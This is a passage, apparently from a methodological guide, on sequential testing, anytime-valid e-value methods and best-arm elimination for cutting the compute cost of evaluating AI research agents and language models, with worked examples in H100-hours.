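Pocock's rule stops earlier when the gap is large, but it requires stronger evidence at the final look. A final gap of 0.18, with p about 0.03, would count as a difference under O'Brien–Fleming but not under Pocock. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, compares the average number of observations used by designs with three looks and a 90% chance of detecting the planned difference. If that difference is real, Pocock's design uses 72% as many observations as a design without interim looks,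 and O'Brien–Fleming uses 80%. If there is no difference, Pocock's uses 14% more and O'Brien–Fleming 1% more. O'Brien–Fleming is therefore the better choice when the evaluator expects the models to be close. A simpler alternative, the Haybittle–Peto rule, requires p < 0.001 at every interim look and p < 0.05 at the end, which keeps the overall false-positive rate close to 5%.

These critical values assume a known standard error, but after one batch the evaluator has only four task differences from which to estimate it. Evaluators usually correct for this by calculating the p-value from the t-distribution and comparing it with the threshold for that look. With four tasks, the mean difference must then be about 5 estimated standard errors from zero to reach Pocock's threshold, instead of 2.41, so a look this early is rarely worthwhile.

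*AdaStop* (2023) adapts group-sequential testing to rank reinforcement-learning agents. It adds runs in groups until it can order the agents, but it compares them on only one task, so it doesn't directly suit a benchmark of 20 tasks.

### When batches change size

Crashes and GPU shortages can disrupt a planned schedule of reviews. Lan and DeMets's alpha spending method allows for this by fixing how much of the 5% error allowance the evaluator may use by each point in the evaluation, rather than when the reviews take place. One simple choice is to allow a total of 0.05t² to be used by the time a fraction t of the tasks is complete.

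If the first look comes after eight of the 20 tasks, t is 0.4 and the evaluator can spend 0.008, so the threshold is p < 0.008. If the next look was due after 14 tasks but crashes leave only 12 complete, t is 0.6 and the total allowance is 0.018, which leaves 0.010 for this look. Software such as the R package gsDesign then sets the threshold so that, if the two models are equal, the probability of crossing a threshold for the first time at this look is 0.010. The evaluator can change the timing of a look because of machine failures, but not in response to promising scores.

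Each look should also include every run in its batch, because counting whichever runs finish first can bias the score, as in asynchronous allocation.

### Stopping because success is unlikely

An evaluator can also stop for futility, when further runs have little chance of showing a difference. Suppose the smallest gap that matters is 0.23, which the full evaluation would detect about 80% of the time, and the measured gap after three batches is 0.02. To reach the final O'Brien–Fleming threshold of 0.17, the gap on the last eight tasks would have to average about 0.39. Even if the true gap were 0.23, this would happen only about 11% of the time. Stopping now saves 48 runs, or 480 H100-hours.

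Futility stops do not increase false positives, because they only remove chances to declare a difference, but they do make the evaluator miss more real differences. Some designs relax the success thresholds in return for futility stops, and the evaluator must then follow both the thresholds and the stops. A futility stop also does not show that the models are equal. In this example, the ordinary 95% interval after 12 tasks runs from −0.19 to 0.23.

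### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for quality control. An evaluator can use it to choose between two specific success rates, and it can stop after any run. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent succeeds on 30% or 60% of new tasks of some kind, and runs the agent once on each randomly drawn task. The evaluator accepts a 5% chance of choosing 60% when the true rate is 30%, and a 20% chance of the opposite mistake.

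The test tracks how many times more probable the results are if the rate is 0.6 than if it is 0.3. The ratio starts at 1. A success multiplies it by 0.6/0.3 = 2, and a failure multiplies it by 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57. Testing stops when the ratio reaches one of two limits:

upper limit = (1 − 0.20)/0.05 = 16

lower limit = 0.20/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.21

The evaluator chooses 0.6 after four straight successes, which bring the ratio to 16, and 0.3 after three straight failures, which bring it to 0.19. If the results are mixed, the test continues.

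The upper limit works because every sequence of results that reaches it is at least 16 times as probable for an agent with a rate of 0.6 as for one with a rate of 0.3. The better agent reaches it about 80% of the time, so the weaker one reaches it at most about 80%/16 = 5% of the time. The same reasoning gives the lower limit.

The test takes about 9 runs on average if the true rate is 0.3 and 12 if it is 0.6. A fixed design with the same error limits needs 17. The agent in the running example succeeds 40% of the time, which is between the two rates. Tests of such agents take longest, averaging about 14 runs at a rate of 0.45, and some last much longer. The evaluator therefore needs a maximum number of runs, after which the result is "undecided". If the test chooses 0.6, the results fit 0.6 much better than 0.3, but the true rate may be different from both.

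### Bayesian stopping rules

By default, Pilditch's software stops testing once the 97% credible interval is less than five percentage points wide. Given the model and prior, this interval contains the success rate with 97% probability. Pilditch tested the software on pass-or-fail, graded and continuous scores, each at low, middling and high performance. Each test completed all the planned runs and recorded where the rule would have stopped, so the scores with and without early stopping came from the same data. Stopping early would have cut the number of runs by 59% to 84% for pass-or-fail scores and by 93% to 97% for continuous scores, which carry more information per run.

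Those runs were single answers from a model. In the running example, a fixed-benchmark interval that narrow would take about 1,050 runs, so 60 research runs would never trigger the default width rule. Stopping early also saves less when other runs are already in progress. In one live test, the rule would have stopped the evaluation after 247 runs, but 259 finished. The 12 extra answers took little compute, but 12 extra research runs would use up to 120 H100-hours.

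In simulations with a fixed number of runs, Pilditch's 94% intervals contained the correct value only about 80% of the time. Most of this shortfall arises because the interval describes the items tested (a fixed-benchmark claim), while the simulation compared it with the mean of the population the items came from (a new-task claim). With that simulation's variances and ten runs per item, an accurate fixed-benchmark interval would contain the population mean about 82% of the time.

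Some Bayesians argue that stopping rules don't affect their conclusions. According to this argument, called the stopping rule principle, the posterior (the updated probabilities) depends only on the prior and on how probable the data are at each possible success rate. Four successes and two failures therefore lead to the same posterior whether the evaluator planned six runs or stopped at the fourth success.

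Patra and Jha accept this but point out that decisions based on the posterior can still produce many false positives. Suppose the evaluator comparing two models starts with a flat prior, which treats all gaps as equally plausible, and stops once one model has a 97.5% probability of being better. The probability reaches that level exactly when the gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, so five looks at two equal models again give a false positive 14% of the time.

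A Bayesian would reply that the flat prior was wrong, because it treats huge gaps as being as plausible as small ones. With a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.10, the same rule requires 4.1 standard errors at the first look and 2.5 at the last, and the false-positive rate falls below 3%. Stopping is harmless to a Bayesian conclusion only if the prior is sound, and an evaluator with data from only a few past models can't be sure of that. Patra and Jha recommend simulating a Bayesian design's error rates in advance. Pilditch also notes that the principle does not strictly cover the software's decisions about individual items, because the prior for those decisions depends on the data.

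### When an interval is narrow by luck

Stopping because an interval is narrow is especially risky when the interval is computed from only a few runs. An evaluator who stopped running seeds in each *CRAX* environment once its interval looked narrow would have stopped too soon in two of them. The first three seeds in those two environments agreed only by luck, and the evaluator could not have detected this from the three-seed intervals.

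If scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation calculated from three runs is less than half the true value about 22% of the time. A rule that stops once the confidence interval is narrow enough is most likely to stop in these cases, where even a 95% interval with the correct small-sample multiplier contains the true mean only about 78% of the time. It helps to set a minimum number of runs before first checking the results, and to estimate run variance from all the tasks together. Alternatively, the evaluator can use the pilot's variances to fix the number of runs in advance.

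### Why early winners look too good

A stopping boundary can keep the false-positive rate at 5% and still leave the estimate biased, because an evaluation is most likely to stop when chance has inflated the measured difference. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulates trials with a true effect of 0.35 and up to ten looks at the data under Pocock's rule. The measured effect averaged 0.53 in trials that found a significant difference, 0.23 in those that did not, and 0.45 across all trials, so even a reader who saw every result would overestimate the effect.

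The same bias affects a single task. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time and the evaluator stops at its first success, successes divided by runs will average 61%. If the evaluator instead stops at the second success, 1 divided by the number of runs before that success is an unbiased estimate of the success rate.

After an early stop, the ordinary confidence interval is also too narrow and the ordinary p-value too small. Statistical methods can correct for this, but researchers rarely use them. If the budget allows another batch, an evaluator can estimate the size of the difference from those runs alone. The report should give the planned stopping boundaries, when each look took place and why the runs stopped.

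### Abandoning a run midway

Abandoning unpromising runs partway through looks like another way to save GPU time. Cheng and colleagues prove a limit on what this can guarantee. They consider runs whose outcome depends on a decisive event, such as the first success. If the event can come at the very last step, a partial run may reveal nothing about the outcome, however cleverly the evaluator chooses which runs to continue. With N planned runs and a budget for m complete ones, the worst-case mean squared error of any estimate of the score over all N is at least

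(N − m)(N + 2) / [6N²(m + 2)]

With 60 planned runs and enough GPU time to finish 30, no method can guarantee a mean squared error below 0.0027, or a typical error below 5.2 percentage points. Finishing 30 runs chosen at random guarantees a typical error of at most 6.5 points, so an ideal method could improve on that guarantee by at most 1.3 points. If the budget doesn't cover one complete run, no method can guarantee a typical error below 50 points.

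This is a worst case, and early events do save money, since a run can end as soon as it meets its success criterion. But Cheng and colleagues also replayed recorded evaluations, using partial results to decide which runs to continue. This typically gave intervals 66% wider for model responses and 90% wider for agents than completing randomly chosen runs and spending any savings on more runs.

Research agents may produce their best result near the end of a run, so counting abandoned runs as failures can lower the score. Suppose 30% of the running example's runs show no progress after five hours, but 15% of those would eventually succeed. Abandoning them all would lower the measured success rate from 0.40 to 0.355. The evaluator can avoid this bias by continuing a random half of the stalled runs and counting each of them twice, in place of the abandoned half. Compared with finishing every run,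 this saves 7.5% of the GPU time but raises the variance of the score by about 19%. The saving outweighs the added variance only if fewer than about 6% of stalled runs would eventually succeed. Cutting every run off at five hours is also legitimate, but the score then measures what the agent can do in five hours.

### Calendar time against runs saved

Sequential methods save the most runs when each run starts only after the previous result is in, which is slow when a run takes ten hours. The table compares three ways to decide whether a success rate is 0.3 or 0.6. The batch version checks the results against Wald's limits after every six runs.

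| Method | Average runs (true rate 0.3 / 0.6) | Average time (true rate 0.3 / 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Wald's test, one run at a time | 9 / 12 | 87 / 120 hours |
| Wald's test, batches of six | 13 / 17 | 22 / 28 hours |
| 17 runs at once | 17 / 17 | 10 hours |

Testing the results after each run saves five to eight runs but takes three to five days longer. At $50 per run for GPU time and model fees, the saving is about $250 to $400. If the rate is 0.6, testing after every six runs saves almost nothing.

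The number of available GPUs matters more than the choice of boundary. An evaluator with 24 GPUs needs five batches for the 120-run comparison anyway, so looking at results between batches adds only grading and review time. That time can be substantial if people have to check suspicious runs for cheating before each look. With 120 GPUs, the whole comparison could run as one ten-hour batch, and splitting it into five batches could increase the time to 50 hours.

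For most research evaluations, checking the results once, halfway through, is a reasonable compromise. Patra and Jha give the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds for this plan as about p < 0.005 at the midpoint and p < 0.048 at the end. In the example, the evaluator would stop after 60 runs if the gap exceeded about 0.32. Otherwise, the evaluator would need a final gap of 0.16, practically the same as with no interim check. If the true gap were 0.30, the evaluation would end halfway about 42% of the time, saving 600 H100-hours each time.

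## Stopping at any time with valid error rates

The thresholds for planned looks assume that the evaluator knows roughly when the evaluation will end, but often nobody does. Colleagues may watch results arrive on a shared dashboard, a new grant may pay for ten more tasks, or a deadline may cut the evaluation short. Anytime-valid methods keep the false-positive rate at or below 5% in all these cases, although they usually need more evidence than a test run only once.

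### Winnings in a fair bet

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that an agent succeeds on more than 30% of new tasks. The hypothesis to reject is that its success rate is at most 0.30. The evaluator draws tasks at random, runs the agent once on each, and imagines a bettor who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis. A success multiplies the bettor's money by 2, and a failure multiplies it by 4/7, or about 0.57. If the success rate is exactly 0.30, the average factor is

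0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1

so the bet is fair. If the success rate is lower, the bettor loses money on average. A large fortune is therefore evidence against the hypothesis. The bettor's money is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true.

To test at the 5% level (α = 0.05), the evaluator rejects the hypothesis once the money reaches 1/α = $20. Successes on five random tasks in a row turn $1 into $2, $4, $8, $16 and then $32, so the evaluator rejects after the fifth. The factors are the same as in Wald's test of 0.3 against 0.6. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that such a test is Wald's test without the lower limit.

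The threshold of 1/α comes from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If the hypothesis is true,

P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the bettor quits on reaching $20. Quitting cannot turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the bettor's final money still averages at most $1. Because the bettor never goes into debt, that average is also at least 20p, where p is the probability of reaching $20. So p is at most 1/20. Similarly, *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (Van Meer and Koning, 2025) states that the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half.

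An evaluator can reject the null hypothesis only if the money reaches $20 at some point. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of that is at most 5%, however long the evaluation lasts. The evaluator can therefore check the results after every run and stop because of a promising result, a broken GPU or a deadline. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 looks, unadjusted tests gave false positives in 37.6% of studies, compared with 2.2% for an e-value test.

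The evaluator can also extend an evaluation that has ended. Suppose the bettor has $8 when the budget runs out, and a second grant pays for another batch. If the new results triple the money, the total is $24 and the evaluator can reject the null hypothesis. With an ordinary test, adding a batch because the first result was nearly significant would raise the false-positive rate. The evaluator must still count every batch, including those that lose money.

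### Setting the stake in advance

The bettor's factor for run t has the general form

1 + λ(X_t − m)

where X_t is the result, m is the hypothesized mean and λ is the stake. With m = 0.3 and λ = 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43, a success gives 2 and a failure gives 4/7, as above. The result can also be a graded score between 0 and 1. A positive stake wins when results are above m, and a negative one wins when they are below it. Keeping λ between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m ensures that the money never becomes negative. To test a hypothesis of the form "at most 0.30", the bettor can use only stakes of zero or more.

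The stake may depend on earlier results but not on X_t. If the evaluator could choose the stake after seeing X_t, they could bet only on successes. The money would then never fall, and it would eventually exceed $20 for any agent that sometimes succeeds.

An evaluator can make this mistake by accident, for instance by tuning the stakes on the same results that the test then counts. Parallel runs create another risk, because their finishing order may depend on their results. The evaluator should number the tasks at random before starting and process the results in that order. The stake for task 12 can then depend on the results of tasks 1 to 11, even if all 12 ran at the same time.

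Any stake chosen this way keeps the error rate at or below 5%, but with a badly chosen stake the test may never reject a false hypothesis. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) treats validity and efficiency as separate properties for this reason. The factors of 2 and 0.57 suit an agent that succeeds 60% of the time. The agent in the running example succeeds 40% of the time, so with these factors the money would typically shrink by about 6% per run, even though the hypothesis is false. The best constant stake for this agent is about 0.48, which gives factors of 1.33 and 0.86. Even with that stake, the money would take about 140 tasks on average, or 1,400 H100-hours, to reach $20.

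### From bets to intervals

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true value with at least a stated probability, however often one looks at the results. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build one by running a separate betting game on the same data for each possible mean m between 0 and 1. Each game starts with $1. After each result, the interval contains every m whose game has less than $20. The game for the true mean is fair, so by Ville's inequality the chance that its money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. Every interval therefore contains the true mean with at least 95% probability, simultaneously across all looks.

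For pass-or-fail results, a simple rule sets the stakes. Before each run, the evaluator estimates the success rate from earlier runs as p̂ = (successes + 1)/(runs + 2) and uses

λ = (p̂ − m) / (m(1 − m))

A success then multiplies the money by p̂/m, and a failure multiplies it by (1 − p̂)/(1 − m). Before the first run p̂ is 0.5, so in the game for m = 0.3 a success turns $1 into $1.67. The estimate rises to 0.67, so a failure on the second run cuts the money to $0.79. Two more successes raise it to $1.32 and then $2.65, so after three successes in four runs, 0.3 is still in the interval.

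Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a rule that also suits graded scores. The bettor puts half the money on the mean being above m and half on its being below. The size of each stake is

√(2 ln(2/α) / (σ̂² t ln(t + 1)))

where σ̂² is the variance estimated from earlier results, starting from a cautious guess of 0.25. The bettor caps the stake at half or three-quarters of the largest safe one. Less variable results lead to larger stakes and, in time, narrower intervals.

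### Five repeats of one easy task

The bet in the opening example is fair because each run is on a new random task. Suppose an agent always solves 30% of tasks and never solves the rest, so its success rate is exactly 0.30 and the hypothesis is true. An evaluator draws one random task, runs the agent on it five times and counts the runs as five observations. If the agent can solve that task, it succeeds every time, the money reaches $32 and the evaluator rejects the hypothesis after learning about only one task. This false rejection happens in 30% of such evaluations, while the test is supposed to limit it to at most 5%.

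Ville's inequality assumes fair bets, and these bets were not fair. After the first success, the agent is certain to succeed again on the same task, but the bettor still wins at odds meant for a 30% chance. Checking the results less often would not help, because the error comes from the odds.

Spreading the repeats over more tasks reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With three repeats per task, the same agent's results multiply the money by an average of 0.3 × 2³ + 0.7 × (4/7)³ ≈ 2.5 per task, when a fair bet would average 1. Over 20 tasks, the evaluator would wrongly reject about 24% of the time.

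The remedy is to bet once per task, on the average of the task's runs. The bet on task i multiplies the money by 1 + λ(X̄_i − m), where X̄_i is that average. For randomly drawn tasks, the expected value of X̄_i is the population mean, however closely the repeats agree, so the bet is fair again. With the original stake, five successes in five repeats multiply the money by 2 instead of 32. Two successes in three multiply it by 1.52, and one in three by 1.05.

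The number of repeats may differ between tasks, but it must not depend on the results of that task's own runs. For example, stopping each task at its first success would inflate its average.

The five successes are still good evidence about that one task. To test the hypothesis that the agent succeeds in at most 30% of its runs at this task, the evaluator can treat each independent repeat as a fair bet and reject the hypothesis after the fifth success. To test a claim about expected performance on a fixed benchmark, the evaluator can draw a task at random from the full list each time, with replacement, and make a fresh run. The expected value of each result is then the benchmark mean.

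*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests vision-language models' understanding of candlestick price charts, applies the same remedy. Its questions come in related pairs within episodes, so it bets on episode averages. It also warns that shuffling the pairs does not remove the dependence within an episode. In PostTrainBench, where 28 tasks share seven target benchmarks, a cautious evaluator would likewise average the tasks within each target benchmark and place only seven bets.

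*Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) extends anytime-valid methods to more complicated grouped data. A cluster is a group of related results, such as one user's purchases or, here, all runs on one task. The sample size is the number of clusters, and the analysis updates only when a cluster is complete. The method allows any dependence among results within a cluster, even if its form is unknown. This suits comparisons in which several models attempt each task, because all the scores on a task form one cluster.

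Lindon gives two versions. One has an exact guarantee if the scores are normally distributed and clusters share the same pattern of variation. The other drops these assumptions and uses cluster-robust standard errors, but its guarantee is only approximate and requires many clusters. Twenty tasks are too few for the approximate version, and pass-or-fail results are too far from normal for the exact one. Betting on task averages is less flexible, but it needs only independent tasks and scores that fall within a known range, so it is the safer choice with so few tasks.

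### Using past results without losing the guarantee

If the target is the recorded score on a fixed list of tasks, with one saved result each, the evaluator can run the tasks in random order without repeating any. Each result then changes the odds on the remaining tasks. Suppose the hypothesis is that the agent solves at most six of 20 tasks. If it solves the first four, then under the hypothesis it can solve at most two of the remaining 16, so a fair bet on the next success pays much more than before. A bettor who expects a 60% success rate would have about $42 after those four successes, compared with $16 if the supply of tasks were unlimited. Seven successes would disprove the hypothesis.

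*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to programs that repeatedly edit themselves and keep an edit only if it scores better. The paper proves that drawing the same task again adds no information about a fixed table of scores. Its method also uses earlier results to predict how each edit will change the score on each task, then bets only on the prediction errors. Poor predictions require extra runs but do not raise the error rate, provided the evaluator fixes them before drawing the random order. In six recorded series of edits, the method made no wrong decisions and needed 19.4% of the scores on average, compared with 39.9% when assuming only that each missing score lay between 0 and 1. One round in these series had 27,000 scores, however, so a benchmark with 20 tasks would have far fewer scores to skip.

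Past results can also guide the choice of tasks. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses earlier models' answers to predict the probability that a new model will answer each question correctly. After each answer from the new model, the method updates these predictions and sets the probability of selecting each question next. Its main rule favors questions likely to rule out values near either end of the current interval.

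They compare two ways to turn the answers into bets. One uses a likelihood ratio. For each possible benchmark mean m, it finds the set of question probabilities that average to m and are closest to the predictions, then compares how well the two sets explain the answer. If the true probabilities were known, no other valid bet would grow faster on average. The other method starts with the average prediction and corrects it after each answer:

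estimate = average prediction + (result − prediction for this question) / (N × selection probability)

where N is the number of questions. This estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, and the bettor bets on it in place of X_t. But rarely selected questions cause large corrections. With N = 20, equal selection probabilities and a prediction of 0.9, a failure changes the estimate by −0.9. If the question had only a 1 in 200 chance of selection, the change would be −9. To stay out of debt, the bettor must then use much smaller stakes. In the game for m = 0.3, the largest safe stake falls from about 0.77 to 0.10.

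Hsu and Shekhar tested both methods on 500 questions, with simulated models that resembled the earlier ones to varying degrees. No selection rule was best throughout, and choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes beat the adaptive rules. The correction method with uniform selection was competitive in all five settings. The likelihood-ratio method's performance fell more when the new model differed from the earlier ones. Hsu and Shekhar computed the intervals with a shortcut that checks only a grid of 200 or 400 values of m, which they say is not strictly valid in general.

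These results fit Ling and colleagues' finding that random subsets are hard to outperform. With 20 research tasks and a handful of past models, predictions would be less accurate than in these simulations, and a poor choice of task could waste 10 H100-hours. The evaluator should therefore run tasks in random order and use past results only to adjust the scores, if at all.

### What the guarantee costs

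The table compares the confidence sequence for pass-or-fail results with an ordinary exact 95% interval, which is valid at only one planned sample size. The confidence sequence uses the stakes based on p̂. In each row, the agent has succeeded on 40% of randomly drawn tasks, each run once.

| Tasks | Successes | Ordinary interval | Confidence sequence | Extra width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.12–0.74 | 0.08–0.81 | 19% |
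| 20 | 8 | 0.19–0.64 | 0.13–0.72 | 30% |
| 40 | 16 | 0.25–0.57 | 0.19–0.64 | 40% |

With 40 tasks, the confidence sequence is about as wide as the ordinary interval with 20. An evaluator who wants the option to stop at any time therefore uses about 200 more H100-hours for the same precision, unless they stop early.

Repeats narrow the confidence sequence as well. If the running example's success rates follow a beta distribution, 20 tasks with three repeats each would typically give an interval of about 0.19 to 0.64 with ideal stakes, compared with about 0.22 to 0.58 for the ordinary interval. Real stakes would give a slightly wider interval than ideal ones because the evaluator has to estimate the variance as results come in.

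For the comparison of two models over five batches of four tasks, O'Brien–Fleming thresholds require a final gap of 0.17 and Pocock's require 0.20. With the same normal approximation, an anytime-valid test tuned for the last batch requires about 3.0 standard errors, or a gap of 0.25. If the true gap were 0.30, the measured gap at the last batch would reach the threshold about 74% of the time with the anytime-valid test and 95% with O'Brien–Fleming. Lowering the anytime-valid test's required gap to 0.17 would take about 2.2 times as many tasks.

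Simulated clinical trials show a similar loss. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) compared designs with 20 equally spaced looks at the data. A group-sequential design detected the treatment effect 86.1% of the time and an e-value test 72.3%, with both using about 140 patients per group on average. When the researchers checked results continuously, the e-value test had the higher detection rate. In other simulations, *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) found that e-value tests detected strong effects almost as often as Pocock's method. It also reports that open-ended tests tend to have less power than designs with a maximum sample size. An open-ended test has to reserve some of its 5% error allowance for runs that may never happen, while a design with a maximum can use the whole allowance by the last run.

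A middle course is to fix the maximum number of trials and check the results after each one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots, where each trial takes human effort and evaluators can often run only 10 to 60. Its method computes in advance which combinations of successes justify stopping after each pair of trials. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. The method assumes that every trial starts from an independently drawn situation, so for research agents it suits single runs on new tasks, not repeated runs on the same task. It also uses only each robot's total number of successes, so it does not benefit from comparing agents on the same tasks.

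Planned looks are better for most research evaluations, because the evaluator knows the maximum budget and results arrive in a few large batches. Anytime-valid methods are worth using when people will watch results continuously, when the timing of looks may depend on the results, or when an extension is likely. An evaluator who expects to follow the plan but might later get more money can combine the two. For example, with a 5% error allowance, the planned looks could use 4 percentage points and an e-value test the remaining 1, with a threshold of 100. The total false-positive rate stays at or below 5%, and only the e-value test continues after the planned end.

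### What the guarantee does not cover

Anytime validity protects against errors caused by stopping or extending an evaluation, but it does not make the tasks representative. If an evaluator runs the easiest tasks first, five early successes will lead to rejection even if the agent fails every later task. Randomizing the task order prevents this, but the conclusion still applies only to the population the evaluator sampled. The guarantee also does not correct the upward bias in scores from evaluations that stop early on good results, so the evaluator should report the whole interval.

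The agent must also stay the same. The method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas assumes that every result has the same expected value, given the earlier ones. If a provider updates the model halfway through, the interval may describe neither version. The evaluator should record the exact version for every run and, if it changes, start again with $1 for the new version.

A change in scoring can look like a change in the agent. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies systems whose outputs a language model grades over time. Its method keeps a fixed set of human-graded outputs and regularly has the current grader rescore some of them. Because the outputs are fixed, a shift in their scores must come from the grader, and a separate e-value test checks for one. The method correctly identified the cause in all 60 trials where the provider replaced the grading model with a newer version, and in 110 of 120 where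 a stricter prompt changed the grades. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary test on recent results, gave false alarms in 75% of the trials in which nothing had changed.

Researchers can copy this check cheaply in their evaluations because regrading a saved output requires no new run. Chen and colleagues paid about $42 to grade each PaperBench replication. At that price, regrading five saved replications after each batch would cost about $210 each time, but a sample of five would reveal only a large change.

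The evaluator must also choose the scoring rule before seeing the results. Computing an e-value for each of several measures and reporting only the largest raises the false-positive rate, just as picking the best of several ordinary tests does. Averaging the e-values is safe, even when they come from the same runs, because if each has an expected value of at most 1, so does their average.

Readers can check an early stop only if they can recompute it. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), which evaluates game-playing agents, proposes publishing the results up to the stopping point, the stopping rule, the time of the first look, the limits assumed for the scores and the fixed settings of the confidence sequence. For research agents, the evaluator should also publish the random task order, the rule for setting stakes and the result of every repeat, so that readers can confirm that each task counted only once.

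## Eliminating weaker models as results arrive

An evaluator comparing several models can stop testing some before others. If the only goal is to find the best of eight models, a precise score for the worst one matters little, and its runs would be better used to compare the leaders.

Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with each model as an arm and each run as a pull. Jamieson and Nowak date the problem to the 1950s in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) describes two forms of it. With a fixed budget, the evaluator sets the number of runs and tries to maximize the chance of picking the best model. With fixed confidence, the evaluator sets a tolerated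 error rate, such as 5%, and continues running models until the evidence meets it. Research evaluators usually face the fixed-budget form, because they know in advance how much they can spend.

### Successive halving with eight models

Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a simple fixed-budget method now called successive halving. The evaluator tests all the models equally, drops the worse half, and repeats with the rest until one model remains. With n models, this takes log₂ n rounds (rounded up). Each round gets the same share of the budget but has about half as many models as the one before, so each remaining model gets about twice as many new runs.

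Suppose the evaluator has eight models and a budget of 240 runs (2,400 H100-hours), and runs each model once per task. Each of the three rounds then gets 80 runs. The last column uses the running example's variances and a correlation of 0.8 between models.

| Round | Models left | New tasks per model | Tasks so far | Standard error of a gap between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0.18 |
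| 2 | 4 | 20 | 30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 70 | 0.07 |

Equal allocation would give every model 30 tasks. If the true success rates are 0.50 for the best model, 0.40 for the runner-up and 0.20 for the other six, equal allocation identifies the best model about 83% of the time and successive halving about 91%. Equal allocation would need almost twice as many runs to reach 91%.

The gain depends on some models being easy to eliminate. If all seven rivals had a success rate of 0.40, the first round would eliminate the best model about a quarter of the time. Equal allocation would also do poorly, with the best model identified only about half the time.

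If a benchmark has only 30 tasks instead of 70, the finalists' last 40 runs can be repeats of those tasks. For a claim about new tasks, this increases the standard error of the gap between the finalists only slightly, from 0.068 to about 0.074.

### An upper-confidence-bound rule

Successive halving follows a schedule set in advance, whereas an upper-confidence-bound rule chooses the next model after every result. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, applied a rule called UCB-E to language models. It calculates an optimistic score for each model:

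bound = average score so far + √(a/n)

Here n is the number of runs the model has had, and a, which they set to 1, determines how much uncertainty counts. The model with the highest bound gets the next run, on a random task it has not yet attempted. Once a weak model's bound falls below the best model's true score, it stops receiving runs. This takes roughly a/gap² runs, so a model 0.30 behind the leader needs about 11 runs and a model 0.10 behind needs about 100.

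In the eight-model example, if the benchmark has 70 tasks and the averages match the true success rates, the rule runs the two leading models on all 70 tasks and each of the others on about 17. Without the 70-task limit, the leader would get about 166 runs and the runner-up only 32, because the leader's high average keeps its bound the highest. Comparing the two would then be hardly more precise than under equal allocation.

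Zhou, Belardi and colleagues replayed recorded results for 153 models on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. UCB-E reliably found the best model, or one they counted as equally good, after evaluating 8% of the model-instruction pairs. Methods that did not adapt to the results needed 80% to 90%. The reduction was smaller when many candidates performed similarly, as with 205 prompts for the same model.

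UCB-E also has a guarantee, but it is too weak to be useful at the scale of research evaluations. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability of choosing the best model, which depends on the sum of 1/gap² over the other models. In the eight-model example this sum is about 167, so the bound is below zero at 240 runs and reaches 95% only at about 50,000. An evaluator should therefore judge such a rule by simulating it with plausible success rates.

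### Running survivors on the same batch of tasks

Waiting for each run to finish before choosing the next would make 240 ten-hour runs take 100 days. UCB-E can select runs in batches, but it works less well with large ones. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues found that batches of 128 did noticeably worse than smaller ones, although 128 was only about 0.1% of the available pairs. A research evaluator with 24 GPUs and 240 runs has to commit a tenth of the budget at a time to keep every GPU in use.

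UCB-E also draws tasks separately for each model, so two models may be scored on different tasks, which loses the advantage of paired comparison. *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (2026) avoids this by modifying successive rejects, a relative of successive halving that drops one model at a time. All remaining models answer the same questions, and the method's guarantee improves as the models' answers become more similar. Across 15 benchmarks, it had a lower average error rate than every method it was compared with, and it could cut the cost of finding the best model by a factor of three.

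The same approach suits research tasks. Before starting, the evaluator puts the tasks in random order. In each round, every surviving model attempts the next batch of tasks, and the evaluator waits for all the runs to finish before dropping any model. With 24 GPUs, a round of 72 runs fills the GPUs exactly three times, so the eight models would attempt 9 tasks each, the last four another 18 each and the last two another 36 each. The three rounds would take about 90 hours, the same as running all 216 runs without elimination. With 216 GPUs, elimination would take 30 hours instead of 10.

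### Filling gaps with predicted scores

Past results can help predict a model's scores on questions it has not attempted. Treating these predictions as real scores is dangerous because a systematic error could make the wrong model look best. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) introduces PULSE, a method that corrects for such errors. PULSE adds a model's observed scores to its predicted scores for the remaining questions, then uses the prediction errors on newly sampled questions to correct the total. Hsu and Shekhar's method does the same for a single model.

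Poor predictions therefore don't bias the estimate, and good ones make it more precise. If predicted and true scores have a correlation of 0.6, the estimate's variance can fall by at least 36%. PULSE also gives less weight to predictions that appear uninformative. It applies UCB-E's rule to the corrected estimates instead of the plain averages.

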